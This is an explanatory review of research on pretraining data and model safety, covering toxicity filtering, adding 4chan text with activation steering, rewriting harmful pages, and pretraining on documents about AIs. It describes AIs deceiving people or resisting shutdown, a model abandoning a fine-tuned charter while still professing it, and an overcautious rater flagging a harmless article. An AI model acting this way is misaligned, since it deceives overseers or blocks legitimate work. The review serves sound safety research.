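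Outsiders can still examine the finished datasets. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They found 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. Repeating text from neglected places in training to make up for the shortage could mean mostly repeating one website. In a third of the language-and-region groups that the researchers analyzed in detail, more than half of the documents came from a single site. In 83 groups, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a machine-translated content farm.

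## Does filtering out harmful text make a model behave better?

A filter for harmful text and a filter for low-quality text remove different pages, because a page can be hateful but well written, or polite but worthless. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that toxic documents, meaning profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening ones, scored higher on quality than other documents. Books partly explain this, because they contained the most profanity and sexual content of any source the researchers examined and also had some of the highest quality scores.

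Many developers still filter out harmful text because they expect a model to imitate its training text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content from a new model's pretraining text. Base models do imitate toxic text, but most people use models that have had further training, and the benefit of filtering is much less clear for those models.

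### Quality and toxicity filters compared

Longpre and colleagues took a copy of C4 made without the banned-word filter, filtered it in different ways, and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting versions. Their quality filter favoured pages similar to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Their toxicity filter used Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how likely a text is to be toxic. They measured how often each model wrote toxic continuations. They also trained each model further on example tasks to test how well it recognized toxic text and answered questions.

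The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on all of the text.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic continuations | Recognizing toxic text | Answering questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, lenient | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity, moderate | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
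| Reverse (drops the least toxic pages) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strict toxicity filter halved the toxic continuations, but the model became worse at recognizing toxic text, which is a skill needed for moderating forums, and at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Having less training text may explain some of that loss, though scores rose slightly with the strict quality filter, which removed even more text.

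The increase in toxic writing after quality filtering is less certain. A filter that removed the highest-quality pages increased it by 9.7%, about as much as the strict quality filter did. Longpre and colleagues also report two different scores for the unfiltered model on two of the three tests used for these figures, and the difference is large on one of them. With the higher scores, the strict quality filter's increase would be only about 4%. The reduction from toxicity filtering is far too large for this discrepancy to explain. However, Perspective API was used both to select the pages to remove and to score the models' writing, so the test shows only that the models wrote less of what this tool counts as toxic.

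### Adding toxic text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mix. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a loss of clean text can't explain the results.

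Their proposed mechanism concerns how a model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. One way to make a model less toxic is steering, which subtracts some amount *k* of the toxicity direction while the model writes. This also shifts every other concept by *k* times its overlap with toxicity. If the overlap is 0.8, subtracting 10 units of toxicity shifts the other concept by 8 units. If it is 0.3, the shift is only 3.

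In a tiny model with 4 dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns became less entangled as researchers added more examples of them. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on little toxic text would represent toxicity in a direction it shares with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would also damage those concepts.

The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 using prompts about 13 demographic groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text.

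| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

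The 4chan model started out more toxic than the C4 model but was less toxic after every correction. Weak steering gave the best result, leaving the 4chan model with less than half the toxicity of the C4 model at almost the same loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but badly damaged the 4chan model, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25. After training on example answers, a standard step in making an assistant, the 4chan model's toxicity was lower than the C4 model's by less than 2 points.

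The 4chan model's advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts. With medium steering, it had a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85, while the C4 model with strong steering had a toxicity of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88.

C4 contains very little toxic text, so the experiment compares training on almost no toxic text with training on a lot of it. It doesn't show that a developer should add 4chan posts to an ordinary crawl, which already contains some toxic text. With steering, the benefit also shrank once 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training mix.

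### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, kept much of the information in harmful web pages but presented it differently in the training data. They rated pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and had a language model rewrite those rated 1 to 3 with explanations of the harm. One page, little more than a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and some website menus, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request and says why, and then turned these dialogues into moral lessons.

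The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text, then gave them all the same safety training. After that, almost none of the models complied with harmful requests. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, as may have happened in the experiment with junk posts, so the researchers next trained the models a little more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

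After training on mathematics, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained only on pages rated 0 complied with 43.8%, so filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model never learned how to respond to harmful material. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral lessons to 20.0%.

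Labeling harmful passages during pretraining reduced the rate further, to about 8%. The researchers inserted a special token at random points in these passages, similar to the token that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models separate useful biographies from junk. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the token. When the researchers introduced the token only after pretraining, the rate was still about 30%.

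The refusals and moral lessons helped more than filtering did, probably because they gave the models practice at what the test measured. They had little effect on overall general ability. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, but scores on trivia questions fell from 35.2% to 33.3% and scores on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports none.

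### Do the two results conflict?

In both papers, models trained on almost no harmful text were harder to make safe, or to keep safe, than models trained on some, so the papers conflict less than their titles suggest. They differ on what to do with harmful text, since Li and colleagues left it unchanged and Maini and colleagues rewrote or labelled it.

The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues counted offensive language, while Maini and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests, and a model can explain how to write malware without using offensive language. Raw 4chan posts made Li and colleagues' base model more toxic, but Maini and colleagues' full method made theirs safer even before further training, cutting compliance from 44% to 11%. The latter method is therefore the better choice for a developer who releases base models or lets customers retrain a model.

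Maini and colleagues' models did better with rewritten harmful pages than with raw ones. But their raw pages came from ordinary web text, which is mostly harmless, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting would work better than deliberately adding 4chan posts. The closest test of labels is Li and colleagues' comparison with two older methods that mark pretraining text by toxicity. Models trained with those methods scored 19.0 and 22.0 for toxicity, somewhat worse than the 16.3 of the 4chan model with weak steering.

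One experiment suggests that raw harmful text in pretraining can make a model behave worse after later training. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in other areas. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial data, raising the share of bad examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, the rate of misbehaviour outside the area of the later training rose from about 7% to 15%, but on the easiest task it barely changed. The shares of bad examples were far higher than Li and colleagues' 10%, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that 10% would have the same effect.

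The effect of safety measures also depends on when they start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting them at the beginning of pretraining with starting them after 20% or 60% of it, using only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the models that best withstood further training. Starting at the beginning worked better when the model used a safety-aware method to choose its words.

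### What the training text says about AI

Text that isn't toxic might also affect how a model behaves. The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model might learn from them how AIs behave and act that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, then another 50 billion tokens, half of them also from DCLM. For one model they removed most text about AI. For two others they added millions of documents written by language models, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations misbehave (for one model) or behave well (for the other). They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between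 a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The 45% for the model trained on ordinary text is close to that, so it is poor evidence that training on web text made the model misbehave. The results of adding documents about well-behaved AIs are much stronger, and they carried over to scenarios that none of the added documents covered. Adding good examples also worked better than removing text about AI, which is similar to what Maini and colleagues found in their experiment.

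The difference persisted after ordinary assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps for the reason Li and colleagues gave for toxicity. Training on the documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

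Leading developers now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success, but Tice and colleagues did not use it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers added the documents after pretraining, then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The documents still had the expected effect on Tice and colleagues' questions, but a smaller one. In realistic chats and in tasks where the model acted on its own, good and bad documents made no consistent difference, and the bad ones sometimes gave better results.

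*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed how easily later training can override such documents. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so a developer who only questioned the model would have missed the change.

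Other kinds of document may have longer-lasting effects. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that documents about its constitution, which describes how its model Claude should act, and stories about admirable AIs both improved Claude's behaviour in tests very unlike those texts. Baines and colleagues report that some effects of this kind have persisted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents about a model's intended values can change what it learns from the same later training. All of these results come from text that developers wrote for the purpose, which is much more concentrated than anything in a web crawl.

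### Who decides what counts as harmful

Longpre and colleagues point out that because Perspective API learned from people's ratings of online comments, it reflects the raters' values and wrongly flags some neutral text. It is still less wasteful than a list of banned words, which, as the previous section described, removes many harmless pages by or about minorities. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, C4's word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic continuations by 26%. The moderate Perspective filter removed 14% and reduced them by almost as much.

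Maini and colleagues wrote their own harm scale, which covers fraud, hacking, disinformation and sexual content as well as abuse, and used GPT-4o-mini to apply it to sample pages. They needed cheaper models to rate the rest, and some of the candidates were far too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harm rating of 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". The researchers chose a different model, but they also took the higher of two programs' ratings for each page. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

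Tice and colleagues filtered text with a list of terms for AI in general and for hostile thinking machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, although few of those pages can have been harmful in any ordinary sense. The average benchmark score fell by only one point, but those benchmarks barely test what a model knows about AI. In MMLU, for example, machine learning is only one of 57 subjects.

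Some developers filter text to keep a model from learning how to do something dangerous, which *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats as separate from filtering for good conduct. The case for removal is stronger here, because users can't get dangerous information out of a model that never learned it. But the same information can also have legitimate uses. The paper suggests that a developer could filter it out, then teach it back to a model for users who need it, which would take the developer far fewer resources than it would take an attacker.
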